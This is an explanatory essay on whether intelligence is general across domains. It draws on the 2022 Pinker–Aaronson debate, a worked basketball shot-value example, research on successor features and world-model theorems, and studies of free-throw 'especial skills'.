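# Is Intelligence General Across Domains? The Basketball Example and the Evidence on Transferable Skill

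## The basketball example and four meanings of "general intelligence"

General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to do well at many different kinds of task. Psychologists have used the phrase for about a century. In the early 1900s, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one intelligence test tended to do well on other, seemingly unrelated ones, and he attributed this to a single general factor. AI researchers later used the word "general" to name a goal of their own, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which commonly means a machine that can do whatever a person can do. Neither field has agreed on a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) recalls that two dozen prominent psychologists gave somewhat divergent answers when two colleagues asked them to define intelligence in 1986. In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter summarized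 some seventy definitions as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts, human or machine.

Some people suspect that the phrase "general intelligence" doesn't refer to anything. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took that position in a 2022 essay and supported it with an example from basketball. If his argument is sound, it makes sense to ask whether a person or a machine is good at particular tasks, but not whether it is generally intelligent.

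### The exchange of June 2022

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains an essay by Pinker, a reply by Scott Aaronson, and Pinker's response. It appeared on Aaronson's blog, Shtetl-Optimized, on June 27, according to Steven Pinker's website (2022). Aaronson is a computer scientist who works on quantum computing and was about to spend a year at the AI company OpenAI. He and Pinker had been arguing by email with several others about whether larger versions of programs like GPT-3, which continues whatever text a user gives it, would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. The others included Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who collected GPT-3's blunders.

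Pinker thought the engineering side of that question ill-conceived because it assumes there is a "general intelligence" that the programs may or may not be approaching. He does accept general intelligence as a statistical pattern in test scores. But he found most descriptions of AGI he had seen circular or mystical. In his view, "smarter than humans in every way" doesn't explain "smarter", and a power to solve any problem is magic. He proposed a mechanistic definition of intelligence as something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". For him, using information means carrying out computations that reflect how the world works, through logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. Attaining a goal means balancing several competing goals well.

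Pinker uses basketball to show that the definition of intelligence needs both a goal and an environment. A strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose on purpose, even though the rules are the same. A strategy can also be smart under the rules of the NBA, the American professional league, and stupid under college rules, even though the team is trying to win in both cases. Pinker names no particular strategy, but real examples are easy to find. Passing to the best shooter helps a team win, so it is a poor strategy for a team trying to lose. Keeping a tall defender under the basket is legal in college play and often sensible, but in the NBA, a defender who stands in the lane for more than three seconds without guarding anyone gives the other team a free throw.

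Pinker argues that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent in itself, an idea he credits to Hume, and that something outside the system has to supply it. He adds that no physical system has complete information about the laws of its world. He concludes that "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". He expects better and better gadgets rather than a wonder algorithm, and he doesn't see why anyone should care whether the best driving program would also make a good baby-sitter.

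Pinker's definition has nearly the same parts as Legg and Hutter's, but he refers to a goal in an environment, while they refer to goals in a wide range of environments, so range is part of what they mean by intelligence. Pinker gives each pairing of goal and environment its own standard of success, and then concludes that each has its own intelligence.

Aaronson offered an example rather than disputing that last step, and admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence. His example was a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein had in 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If minds are computations, a neuron-by-neuron simulation of Einstein's brain would do this, however far off such a simulation may be in practice. Aaronson then added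 equally fast simulations of John von Neumann, the mathematician Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all free to confer with thousands of copies of themselves. He argued that pretty much anyone would call the result superintelligent, which settles the philosophical question and leaves an engineering one.

Pinker answered that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein", citing his record in quantum physics and his advice in the early 1950s that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. Pinker sees brilliance as a mechanism that does particular things in particular ways, and he argued that running it faster doesn't let it do more kinds of things. He added that science wouldn't speed up by the same factor, because the space of possible theories is exponentially large and experiments can't be hurried. Aaronson objected in the comments that the point about theories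 changed the thought experiment, in which the simulated Einstein already has whatever knack the real one had for finding shortcuts through that space before anyone speeds him up.

He was right about the switch, but Davis found a weaker point. Davis suggested that running an old-fashioned scientist of 1910, who rejected both relativity and atomic theory, a thousand times faster would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. He also saw very little reason to think that Austen's exceptional qualities of mind had anything in common with Ramanujan's.

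Aaronson's example of a sped-up Einstein helps less with the basketball question than it seems to, because Einstein's enormous ability is mostly in one field. Aaronson gets breadth only by adding more people, and a group of specialists could cover every subject without including a generalist. Pinker could accept everything Aaronson says about the group and still say that each member has a different kind of intelligence.

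### A strategy and the player who thinks of it

The reply that bears most directly on basketball came from a reader, Andrew Gauthier, in comment 21 under Aaronson's post. He suggested that Pinker was confusing a strategy with the system that produces it. Gauthier accepted Pinker's definition but objected to the step from countless environments to countless intelligences, which works only if "environment" is defined so narrowly that NBA rules and college rules count as two environments. The same basketball player can devise strategies for both, and can also drive a car, translate languages, empty a dishwasher, look after a child and work out how proteins fold, "though to varying extents". Gauthier preferred to treat the world itself as the environment, so that a generally intelligent system is one that can use information to attain goals across the wide range of situations in the world. He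 granted that performance will differ from field to field, and conceded the example of Einstein's politics, but the overlap seemed to him sufficient to keep a single concept.

In the same comment, Gauthier wrote that a robot trained only to empty dishwashers may fail as soon as a cat sits on the counter, a child stands in the way or the sprinklers go off. He thought a system with a fuller world model, meaning an internal way to predict the results of an action, would have no trouble. He gave no data for this.

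The distinction between strategy and system is sound, and Chollet drew a similar one three years earlier. He describes an engineer who works out how to solve a task from an IQ test and writes the solution as a program. The program gets the answers right, but Chollet considers it no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. All the intelligence was the engineer's. It shows in the engineer's ability to use the same process on a vast range of unfamiliar problems.

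Chollet points out that when a person plays chess at a high level, we can safely assume they have some wider ability, because nobody is born knowing chess and they must have used that ability to learn it. We can't assume the same of a machine, because engineers can put the skill in directly. So a good strategy, in chess or basketball, doesn't reveal what kind of thing produced it. Gauthier's list therefore claims more than his argument supports. Few would doubt that one player can handle two sets of rules. But he also claims that the same thing in the player's head deals with proteins and toddlers, and his only support for this is that the player has just one head.

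### Two meanings of "coherent"

*More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), posted on July 21, was the second round of their debate. It began with a question from Sarah Constantin, who asked why the general factor in human test scores should lose its meaning beyond the human range. Pinker thought the factor was irrelevant to AI. He also repeated that "superintelligence" was an incoherent notion, but he and Aaronson meant different things by "coherent".

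Pinker wrote that anyone can define a miracle, a perpetual motion machine or a square circle, and could even recognise one, but that this doesn't make any of them coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable". Aaronson replied that by "coherent" he basically meant "we could recognize it if we saw it". Miracles and perpetual motion machines pass this test, although presumably neither can exist. A square circle fails, because an employee whose boss wanted one by tomorrow morning would have to ask what the boss had in mind. Aaronson later granted that even "square circle" could be read as a coherent description of something impossible. If Pinker now agreed that people would know superintelligence when they saw it, the remaining disagreement was about what nature allows. Aaronson saw no reason for pessimism about that, since the width of the birth canal and a tight energy budget limited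 the size of the human brain, and evolution never tuned it for algebraic number theory.

Pinker then restated his position in a message that Aaronson quotes under the post. He argued that superintelligence is incoherent in the same way as Superman's powers, because it "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world". Flight, X-ray vision, cold breath and superhuman strength can be listed together, and machines can have some of these powers, each through its own technology. But no single physiology produces them all, so engineers have nothing to scale up.

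The important word in that message is "single". A warehouse containing an aeroplane, an X-ray machine and a crane is easy to build and has several of Superman's powers, but nobody would call its contents a single phenomenon. So a thing can be physically realisable without meeting the requirement in Pinker's restatement. Aaronson's test can't distinguish these cases, because people recognise a thing by its abilities and Pinker is asking what produces them.

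Aaronson still had a good answer. He wrote that a sceptic in the nineteenth century could have scoffed at the idea of one device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing difficult calculations, and asked why a single superpower would enable such different abilities. The programmable digital computer enables them all. A varied list of abilities can therefore have a single source, though it may also have none, as with Superman's powers. Finding out which kind of list intelligence is requires examining the mechanism. One reader, Peter Gerdes, thought "coherent" was a poor choice of word, and he seems right.

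### Six terms

Some of this muddle comes from vocabulary. The table fixes six words, with examples from the sports hall.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What counts as success in a task | Winning the game, or losing it on purpose |
| Environment | The situation and rules under which someone pursues a goal | A game under NBA rules, or under college rules |
| Strategy | A particular way of acting in a given environment for a given goal | Keeping a tall defender under the basket |
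| Capacity | Whatever in a person or system produces strategies | A player's sense of where opponents will move next |
| Domain | A family of tasks that draw on similar knowledge | Basketball, chess, child care |
| Transfer | The effect of learning one task on performance or learning in another | Years of handball making basketball easier, or harder, to pick up |

Pinker is right that a strategy is smart or stupid only relative to a goal and an environment, but a capacity can be useful for more than one combination of the two. A player's sense of where opponents will move helps in winning a game, and it helps just as much in losing one without arousing suspicion. The word "capacity" is deliberately neutral about whether one process produces all of a player's strategies or fifty separate ones do.

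The boundaries between domains are blurry. Coaching basketball requires much of the same knowledge as playing it, but also much that a player never needs. The exact boundaries don't matter here, but the distance between domains does. Psychologists call transfer near when two tasks are alike and far when they are not. College basketball and NBA basketball are about as near as two tasks can be, while basketball and protein folding, which Gauthier's comment links in a single sentence, are very far apart.

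### Four senses, and the evidence each one needs

The plainest meaning of "general intelligence" is broad competence, which is doing well at many kinds of task by whatever means. The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggested something similar in his comment on Aaronson's post. He thought one could define a useful general intelligence as a system that would make an above-average worker in 80 per cent of professions, starting with those that people can do remotely. To test such a claim, an examiner gives the system a wide and fair sample of tasks and scores the results. If the system does badly in a large share of the domains, the claim is false.

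Shared processing is the claim that the same internal processes are at work in many kinds of task. High scores in twenty domains are no evidence for it, since twenty separate processes could have produced them. An investigator has to observe the mechanism or, better, disable one component and check which abilities suffer. If chess, arithmetic and map-reading all get worse while other abilities don't, those three probably relied on that component. A gentler method is to have someone do two tasks at once. If both need the same process, each should interfere with the other. Activity in the same brain region during two tasks is weaker evidence, because neighbouring circuits may be doing different jobs.

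A common factor is a property of a population, not of an individual. It exists when people who do better at one kind of task tend to do better at the others, and the evidence for it is that their scores on different tests correlate positively. Statisticians call the common factor in human mental test scores *g*. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. A large group's results in sprinting, marathon running, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws should all correlate, although fitness emerges from many ingredients and doesn't reduce to any one of them.

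The remaining sense is general learning ability, the ability to learn many kinds of new skills from limited experience. Chollet traces the contrast between this ability and skill at particular tasks to the early history of AI. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined the field as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. According to a later paraphrase, John McCarthy wanted machines to do tasks they had neither seen nor been prepared for.

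Acquired skill is poor evidence of learning ability because, as *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out, whoever has acquired the most skills may just have had more time. The paper's measure is the speed at which a system acquires skills divided by the amount of experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed to acquire them. A fair test therefore uses tasks that neither the system nor its makers knew beforehand, and the tester records what the system needed as well as how it performed.

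Without that account, a very unintelligent device can pass. Chollet describes a table that stores situations along with the right action for each, and handles any new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. Given unlimited examples of a video game, it can play the game at any desired level of skill, but it will be useless for anything that doesn't closely resemble an entry in the table. Chollet calls this "buying" skill, and notes that engineers can do it with training data or with knowledge that they write into the system by hand.

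So the word "limited" in the definition is essential, but not everybody includes it. A reader of the June post, signing as Michael M, defined general intelligence as the ability to understand any system, or solve any problem, given enough time. That definition concerns what a mind can eventually do, whereas Chollet's concerns how much experience and inherited knowledge it needs to get there. A slow mind with a long life could do well by Michael M's standard and badly by Chollet's. Intelligence may also involve more than learning. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, one speaker grants that efficiency in acquiring skills is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it.

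General learning ability is also distinct from transfer. A system might learn every new skill quickly without any help from the skills it already had. To demonstrate transfer, an investigator has to compare learners who practised an earlier task with similar learners who did not.

### How the senses come apart

Suppose a box contains a chess program, a translation program, a tax program and ten thousand others, with a switch that sends each request to the right one. The box has broad competence, but the programs need not share any code, so it has no shared processing apart from the switch, and it will never learn anything. A newborn child is competent at almost nothing, so a test of current performance would rank it far below the box, but within some years the child can learn a language, basketball and perhaps tax law.

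Suppose a thousand households own such boxes, and richer households buy better programs for every slot. Boxes that play chess well will also tend to translate well and prepare good tax returns, so there will be a common factor, produced by differences in wealth. Now suppose there are a thousand identical copies of a system that uses one process for everything. Every copy gets the same scores, so there are no differences to correlate and no common factor, even though all the processing is shared. We therefore cannot safely infer shared processing from a common factor, or separate mechanisms from the lack of one.

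Learning ability also doesn't imply shared processing. A child might learn grammar, faces and ball games quickly, using a different mechanism for each. Evolutionary psychologists have defended a similar view, that the mind is a collection of special-purpose adaptations, against the older view that it is a blank slate that can turn any experience into skill. Chollet thinks both views are probably wrong.

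Seen this way, the people who argued in 2022 contradicted one another less than they thought. Pinker mainly objected to the idea of a single mechanism behind all intelligent behaviour, which is the most extreme form of shared processing, but enough of his gadgets together would produce broad competence. Aaronson's community of fast geniuses has broad competence too, and he never said that its members shared any process. Gauthier conflated the plainly true claim that a basketball player can do many things with the claim that the same underlying system does all of them, which could mean only that they happen in the same person.

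Researchers still disagree about what the word covers. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort prominent definitions of AGI by whether a system must be able to do tasks without further learning or must be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. The first criterion separates broad competence from general learning ability, but nothing in the scheme corresponds to shared processing or a common factor. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way, chiefly because people are good at only a narrow range of all possible tasks. That argument concerns the range of human abilities, so someone could accept it and still believe that people use the same processes for most tasks within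 that range.

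## Do different strategies come from the same capacity?

Pinker and Gauthier agree that a change of goal or rules can turn a smart strategy into a stupid one. They disagree about what this implies about the player, and each leaves out a step in the argument.

### Pinker's argument in steps

The essay that Aaronson hosted contains roughly this argument:

1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment.
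2. Whether a strategy is intelligent depends on the goal and the environment.
3. Goals come from outside the system.
4. No physical system knows everything about its world.
5. Therefore, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.

The definition describes an ability, whereas the basketball examples describe strategies. The New Savanna blog post *just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022) notes that the definition makes intelligence a relation between a device and the environment in which it operates. How well an ability works can therefore depend on the environment, but different environments don't necessarily require different abilities. The number of environments doesn't show whether the strategies used in them come from many abilities or one, just as the number of locks in a building doesn't show whether the caretaker carries many keys or a single master key.

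In the cases Pinker chose, a strategy's merit depends on the goal and environment, but some strategies are less dependent on them than others. For example, learning the rules and keeping track of the score help both a team that wants to win and a team that wants to lose by exactly four points.

The point about goals coming from outside doesn't support Pinker's conclusion. If a goal comes from outside, the system that receives it can stay the same when the goal changes, as a thermostat does when someone turns its dial. Pinker does write that a goal must be "built into" a system, and a device with one fixed setting would need replacing if the goal changed. But a coach who decides to lose on purpose can keep the same players.

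Incomplete information rules out an all-knowing system, and Pinker uses it mainly for that. It also limits how many environments one system can master, but the limit could be two or two million. (The no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result about averages over all possible problems, concerns the extreme case.)

To get from "a strategy's merit depends on the goal and the rules" to "each goal and set of rules needs its own intelligence", the argument needs a premise that Pinker never states: if two combinations of goal and environment call for different strategies, different intelligences must produce those strategies. This premise fits badly with Pinker's own view that people balance several goals, including comfort, reputation and curiosity. People who do this change strategy whenever the balance shifts, and the premise would imply that they need a different intelligence each time.

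If "intelligences" means standards for judging strategies, the conclusion is compatible with general intelligence. There are as many of these standards as there are goals and environments, but one player might meet a great many of them.

### One choice under four conditions

The NBA introduced a three-point line for the 1979–80 season. U.S. men's college basketball had no nationwide line until 1986–87, although some conferences tried one earlier. For seven seasons, a long-range basket earned three points in the NBA and usually two in college.

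Suppose, for illustration, that a player makes 36 per cent of long shots and 48 per cent of mid-range shots. The average value of a shot is the chance that it goes in multiplied by the points it earns. A team trying to lose could throw the ball into the stands, but suppose it wants to look honest and instead takes whichever of these two shots has the lower average value.

| | With a three-point line | Without a line |
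|---|---|---|
| Average value of a long shot | 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 points | 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 points |
| Average value of a mid-range shot | 2 × 0.48 = 0.96 points | 2 × 0.48 = 0.96 points |
| Best choice for a team trying to win | Long shot | Mid-range shot |
| Best choice for a team trying to lose | Mid-range shot | Long shot |

Changing the goal reverses the choice, and so does changing the rule. But all four answers use the same two probabilities, 0.36 and 0.48, and the same procedure: predict what each shot will lead to, work out what that is worth, and compare. The rule changes only the number of points in the multiplication, and the goal changes only whether the player wants the larger or the smaller result.

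The best strategy can change even when the rules and the goal stay the same. Suppose a team wants to win, the three-point line is in force and there is time for one last shot. A mid-range shot goes in 48 per cent of the time and a long shot 36 per cent. If the team is one point behind, either shot wins the game if it goes in, so the player should shoot from mid-range. If the team is two points behind, the player should take the long shot, because a mid-range shot only ties the game and, with even chances in overtime, leads to a win 24 per cent of the time. If we counted a separate intelligence whenever the best strategy changed, we would have to count one for each of these scores.

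The example leaves out how defenders respond to the rule. Once a long shot earns three points, they will guard it more closely, and the player won't keep making 36 per cent. If the figure falls to 31 per cent, a long shot is worth 0.93 points, and both answers in the column with the three-point line are wrong. A rule change can therefore affect how often a shot goes in as well as how much it is worth. A player who calculates can get both answers right again by correcting that one percentage.

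### Shared knowledge and shared procedure

The four answers depend on knowledge, including the two probabilities and the scoring rules, and on the procedure of predicting, valuing and comparing outcomes. In basketball the player needs both every time, so the example can't show which matters more. Babysitting is more informative because a player's 36 per cent chance of scoring from long range doesn't help in guessing whether a two-year-old will go to sleep, but the procedure could still be useful. A babysitter can predict what the child will do if the television goes off now or in ten minutes, decide which outcome is better, and choose accordingly.

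The procedure is of little use without knowledge. Someone who follows it perfectly but has no idea how hard the two shots are might give each a 50 per cent chance. With the three-point line, this person values the long shot at 1.5 points and the mid-range shot at 1.0, and chooses correctly for either goal. Without the line, both shots are worth 1.0, and the person has to guess. Even the two correct choices depend on knowing something about basketball, that a long shot earns three points. In the nursery, the same person wouldn't know what to predict or what counts as a good outcome.

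Two tasks could also share the procedure "predict, value and compare" without sharing any processing, because the description is abstract enough to fit several separate mechanisms. A brain might make predictions about basketball in one set of circuits and predictions about child care in another.

### Gauthier's reply and a card with four lines

Gauthier's comment can also be written as steps:

1. A strategy is one thing, and the system that produces it is another.
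2. The same player can produce strategies for NBA rules and for college rules.
3. The same player can also do very different things, such as looking after a child and working on protein folding, to varying extents.
4. The environment that matters for general intelligence is the world as a whole.
5. Therefore, a single concept of general intelligence is worth keeping.

The shot example shows how a player could use the same capacity under both sets of rules. One possible counterexample is enough to refute Pinker's unstated premise that different strategies must come from different capacities. But the example doesn't show that real players work this way, since a veteran may shoot from habit without comparing anything.

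Suppose a player carries a card that lists which shot to take for each of the four combinations of goal and rule. The card contains no probabilities or comparisons, yet a player who follows it makes the right choice every time. The card is a small version of the stored table that Chollet used to show how engineers can "buy" skill. Correct choices in all four cases therefore don't show whether the player has a common capacity or four separate instructions.

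Even if we assume that the player does calculate, we can infer little about the probabilities from the four choices. Taking the long shot to win with the line implies that three times its chance is more than twice the mid-range chance. Taking the mid-range shot to win without the line implies that the long shot is less likely to go in. So the long-shot chance is between two-thirds of the mid-range chance and all of it, and the choices of the team trying to lose don't narrow that range. In the example it is three-quarters, but many other pairs of probabilities would produce the same four choices.

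A new case can distinguish a player who follows the card from one who calculates. Suppose an exhibition league makes long shots worth two and a half points. The card has no line for this, but a calculating player who wants to win will compare 0.90 expected points from a long shot with 0.96 from mid-range, and shoot from mid-range. A change in the facts can also distinguish them. If closer defence cuts long-shot accuracy to 31 per cent, the calculating player corrects one number, while somebody has to find and rewrite two lines on the card.

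The card also grows faster than the list of things the calculating player needs to know. For ten goals and ten sets of rules, the card needs a hundred lines, one for each combination. The calculating player needs to know the ten goals, the ten sets of rules and one set of probabilities, provided that the rules don't change the probabilities.

A card is still possible, because its maker can add lines for any listed case. It is at a disadvantage only in cases the maker didn't foresee, and a large enough card will cover many of those by luck or by their similarity to listed cases. Whoever wrote the correct lines presumably had the relevant knowledge, but that person needn't be the player.

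### Separating predictions from rewards

AI researchers have built systems that share knowledge across goals much as the calculating player does. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked on programs that learn from rewards which actions to take. They wanted a program to reuse what it had learned when the rewards changed but the workings of the environment didn't. Their method extends an idea that Peter Dayan published in 1993, and it starts by splitting the reward for a single step into two parts:

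reward = φ · w

Here φ is a list of features, meaning things that may happen in that step, and w is a list of weights, which give the worth of each feature in the current task. The dot tells the reader to multiply matching entries and add up the results. The same split then works for the long-run value of an action:

value = ψ · w

The entries of ψ are the successor features. Each one predicts how much of a feature the program will collect in total, counting later amounts for less, if it takes the action and then follows a given policy, or rule for choosing actions. Because preferences enter only through the weights w, a program that has learned ψ can value its actions in a new task as soon as it has the new weights.

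The shot example fits this scheme. Let the features be a basket from long range and a basket from mid-range. Then ψ is (0.36, 0) for the long shot and (0, 0.48) for the mid-range shot. For a team trying to win, the weights are (3, 2) with the three-point line and (2, 2) without it. For a team trying to lose, they are (−3, −2) and (−2, −2). Choosing the shot with the higher value gives all four answers in the table. In this example, the goal of winning and the NBA rules both change only what a basket is worth, although Pinker presents the first as a goal and the second as an environment.

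Some rules, though, would require the program to learn new predictions. The NBA, for example, limits how long a defender who isn't guarding anyone may stand in the lane, which changes where defenders go and therefore which shots succeed.

Barreto and colleagues combined the predictions with a second idea. The program stores successor features for the policies it learned in earlier tasks. In a new task, it works out what each stored policy would be worth after each possible action, and takes the action with the highest figure. They proved that if the predictions are exact, this does at least as well in the new task as any of the stored policies would. They also proved a limit on how far it can fall short of the best possible policy:

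shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance to the nearest solved task + ε)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. φ_max is the largest size of the feature list, ε is the largest error in the estimated values, and the distance is between the two tasks' weights. A program that has solved a very similar task is therefore sure to do well, but the guarantee weakens as the distance grows. In the basketball example, the distance from winning with the line is 1 to winning without it and about 7.2 to losing with it, so by this measure switching to college rules is a small change compared with losing on purpose.

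Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms. The program had to reach a goal region and could pick up three classes of object on the way. Every 20,000 steps, they randomly drew new rewards for each class, so an object worth collecting in one task could be worth avoiding in the next. Over 250 tasks, the method earned more than twice as much reward on average as another method that also reused old policies. That second method earned about twice as much as a standard learner. In another experiment, a simulated two-joint arm had 12 target positions but practised on only four. As it learned to reach one target, it also got better at reaching the others, including those it never practised.

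These gains from shared knowledge are real, but they don't quite establish Gauthier's single underlying system. The program in the four rooms stored a new set of successor features each time the task changed. It had a common list of features but a growing library of policies, so the result partly supports Pinker too. The predictions also assume that the program will keep following a particular policy, so they can mislead if it switches to another. That doesn't matter for a single shot, but over a whole game, predictions about a player who keeps trying to win will be poor guides to a player who means to keep losing.

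### Recovering knowledge from choices

Successor features are one way to build a flexible system. Researchers at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, have asked whether every sufficiently flexible system must contain knowledge of how its environment works. One of their results covers new goals and another covers changed environments, as Pinker's two examples do.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite set of states, and each action in each state leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The paper defines a world model as any estimate of those probabilities with limited error. Other writers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists meanings ranging from predictive models to learned simulators and programs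 that generate future observations and actions together.

The goals in the theorem are sequences of smaller goals, and the agent may have a choice between two sequences. The number of steps in a sequence is its depth, n. The agent must be reasonably competent: on every goal up to that depth, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can query such an agent's choices can estimate each probability P in the environment with an error no larger than

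√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses choices between incompatible bets. In basketball terms, a questioner asks a player to commit to making either at most *r* of 100 long shots or more than *r*. The player must take every shot in the same way and may not miss on purpose. When *r* is small, a player who judges their own accuracy well will bet on "more than *r*". As the questioner raises *r*, the player switches to "at most *r*". For a player who makes 36 per cent of these shots, the switch comes at 36, so the questioner can learn the player's accuracy from the bets alone.

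With illustrative values of n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees that the estimate for that player is within about 7 percentage points of the true value. With n = 1,001, the margin falls to about 2 points. The 7-point margin is too wide to show which shot in the table is better, since the long shot is better only if it goes in more than 32 per cent of the time. Both margins are worst cases, so actual errors may be smaller.

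Richens and colleagues proved that no such estimate is possible for agents that care only about what happens immediately. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not by how much. A single choice between two shots is a decision of this kind, so four correct answers are not enough to determine the probabilities. The theorem applies only to agents that pursue longer plans.

Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

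The theorem doesn't rule out a card with many lines. A table that lists the right action for every goal and history is also a policy, so the same questions would recover the same probabilities from it. The theorem shows how much information a competent agent must contain, but not how the agent stores it. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

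The earlier result, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns changed environments. The paper models an agent that makes one decision and scores well or badly depending on variables in its environment. Interventions alter those variables, as when a treatment changes the health of every patient on a ward. Suppose the agent knows what has changed and still makes the best decision after every intervention in a very large set. Then, except in rare finely balanced cases, its decisions reveal the full causal model, meaning which variables affect which and with what probabilities. If its decisions are only nearly the best, they reveal an approximate model. The proof again uses the point at which the agent's choice switches, this time as the researcher varies a mixture of interventions.

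The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the score, so it covers predicting the result of a basketball game but not playing in one. Richens and Everitt expected their proofs to extend to the second kind of task, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title describes that extension. Richens and Everitt also kept the agent's objective fixed, so their result covers changes in how the world works but not a change of goal from winning to losing.

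Richens and colleagues compared the two theorems and showed that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. Suppose a team tends to win when its arena is full. A gambler can profit from that pattern without knowing why it holds, but a club that plans to fill the arena with free tickets needs to know whether the crowd helps the team win or comes because the team is winning.

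Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakened the assumptions. His agents may choose partly at random, need only do well on average, and may see only part of their environment. With such agents, an even-money bet on whether something will happen shows only whether the agent thinks it more likely than not. To recover the actual probability, the questioner has to offer the same bet against lotteries with different known odds and see at which odds the agent switches. The title of another 2026 paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, suggests a similar extension.

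Nayebi also pointed out that in all these results, the tasks determine what an agent must know. No theorem can prove that an agent must track a distinction that never affects how well it achieves its goals.

### From two sets of rules to every task

These results support Gauthier's basketball example. But his list also includes toddlers and proteins, and the theorems apply only to a given environment or family of environments. An agent that can reach every goal in one environment with 20 states may be unable to reach goals in another with 21.

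Gauthier treats the whole world as a single environment, but this doesn't show that different strategies come from the same capacity. It only redefines many environments as one, without changing what is in the player's head. The theorem about goals also wouldn't apply to the whole world, because it requires that an agent can get from any state to any other. Players can't return to being young, and some things that go wrong in a nursery can't be put right. The theorem also requires competence at all the goals, whereas Gauthier claims only that the player manages "to varying extents".

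Even if the assumptions held, the resulting model might consist of separate parts. In a world made up of a basketball court, a nursery and a corridor between them, an agent that was competent everywhere would have to encode both the odds of a long shot and the habits of the child. It could keep each in a separate mechanism and still satisfy the theorem.

Nayebi considers a similar case, in which the tests fall into separate blocks. An agent with a good average score must preserve the information that each block requires, but the guarantee for a block weakens as its share of the tests shrinks. If half the tests concern basketball and one in a hundred concerns child care, the guarantee is fifty times looser for child care than for basketball, so an agent could score well overall and still be terrible at child care.

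The theorems partly support Gauthier's remark about the dishwasher robot. A robot that copes with every intervention on the things that affect its work must encode how those things affect it. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any objective defined on the variables it contains. But their interventions change the values of existing variables, and they note that adding new variables is a different kind of change. The proof therefore covers a cat on the counter only if the model already has a variable for animals on counters. Without one, the robot may fail, however good its model of plates and racks is.

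To show that everything on his list has a common source, Gauthier would need evidence that something learned in one task is also used in another. The easiest place to look is between sports, which are much more alike than basketball and babysitting.

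## What athletes carry from one task to another

Sport offers researchers many ways to test how much of a person's skill carries over when a task changes. A player can step two feet back, turn professional under new rules, or take up another sport. On the strictest reading of Pinker's argument, every environment needs its own intelligence, so little skill should carry over even when the change is small. If Gauthier is right, athletes should keep a good deal of their skill even through large changes.

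### Two feet from the free-throw line

A free throw is an unopposed shot that a player takes after certain fouls, from a line 15 feet from the basket. Players normally take it as a set shot, with both feet on the floor. Defenders can easily block a set shot in open play, so players seldom practise it from anywhere else. Researchers can therefore compare a very heavily practised shot with nearly identical shots that get little practice.

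*Especial Skills* (Keetch, 2009) describes a series of such comparisons. Keetch published the first in 2005 with Schmidt, Lee and Young. Eight men from a top-division college team in California, each with more than 12 years of experience, took 50 set shots from each of seven distances between 9 and 21 feet. The order was scrambled, so they rarely shot from the same spot twice in a row. Accuracy fell with distance in roughly a straight line. To predict each player's accuracy at 15 feet, the researchers fitted a line to his results from the other six distances. The predictions averaged 72 per cent, but the players made 80.8 per cent of their shots from there.

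Eight women from a Canadian university team showed the same surplus. The researchers graded each shot from 0 to 3 and converted the total to a percentage. The women scored 74.9% at the free-throw line, against an expected 68.4%. When a tarpaulin hid the markings on the floor, they scored 76.7% against an expected 66.9%, so they didn't need to see the line. Their jump shots, which players practise from all over the court, showed no surplus (75.4% against 74.5%), and neither did the set shots of nine recreational players (28.8% against 28.0%). These results make it unlikely that the surplus comes from fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve.

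Keetch calls the free throw an "especial skill", meaning that massive practice has made players better at it than at other skills in its class. Researchers have since found a similar advantage in baseball pitchers throwing from the regulation distance. In *Especial Skill Effect Across Age and Performance Level* (2013), researchers tested 37 male basketball players in four groups and again found the effect in senior players.

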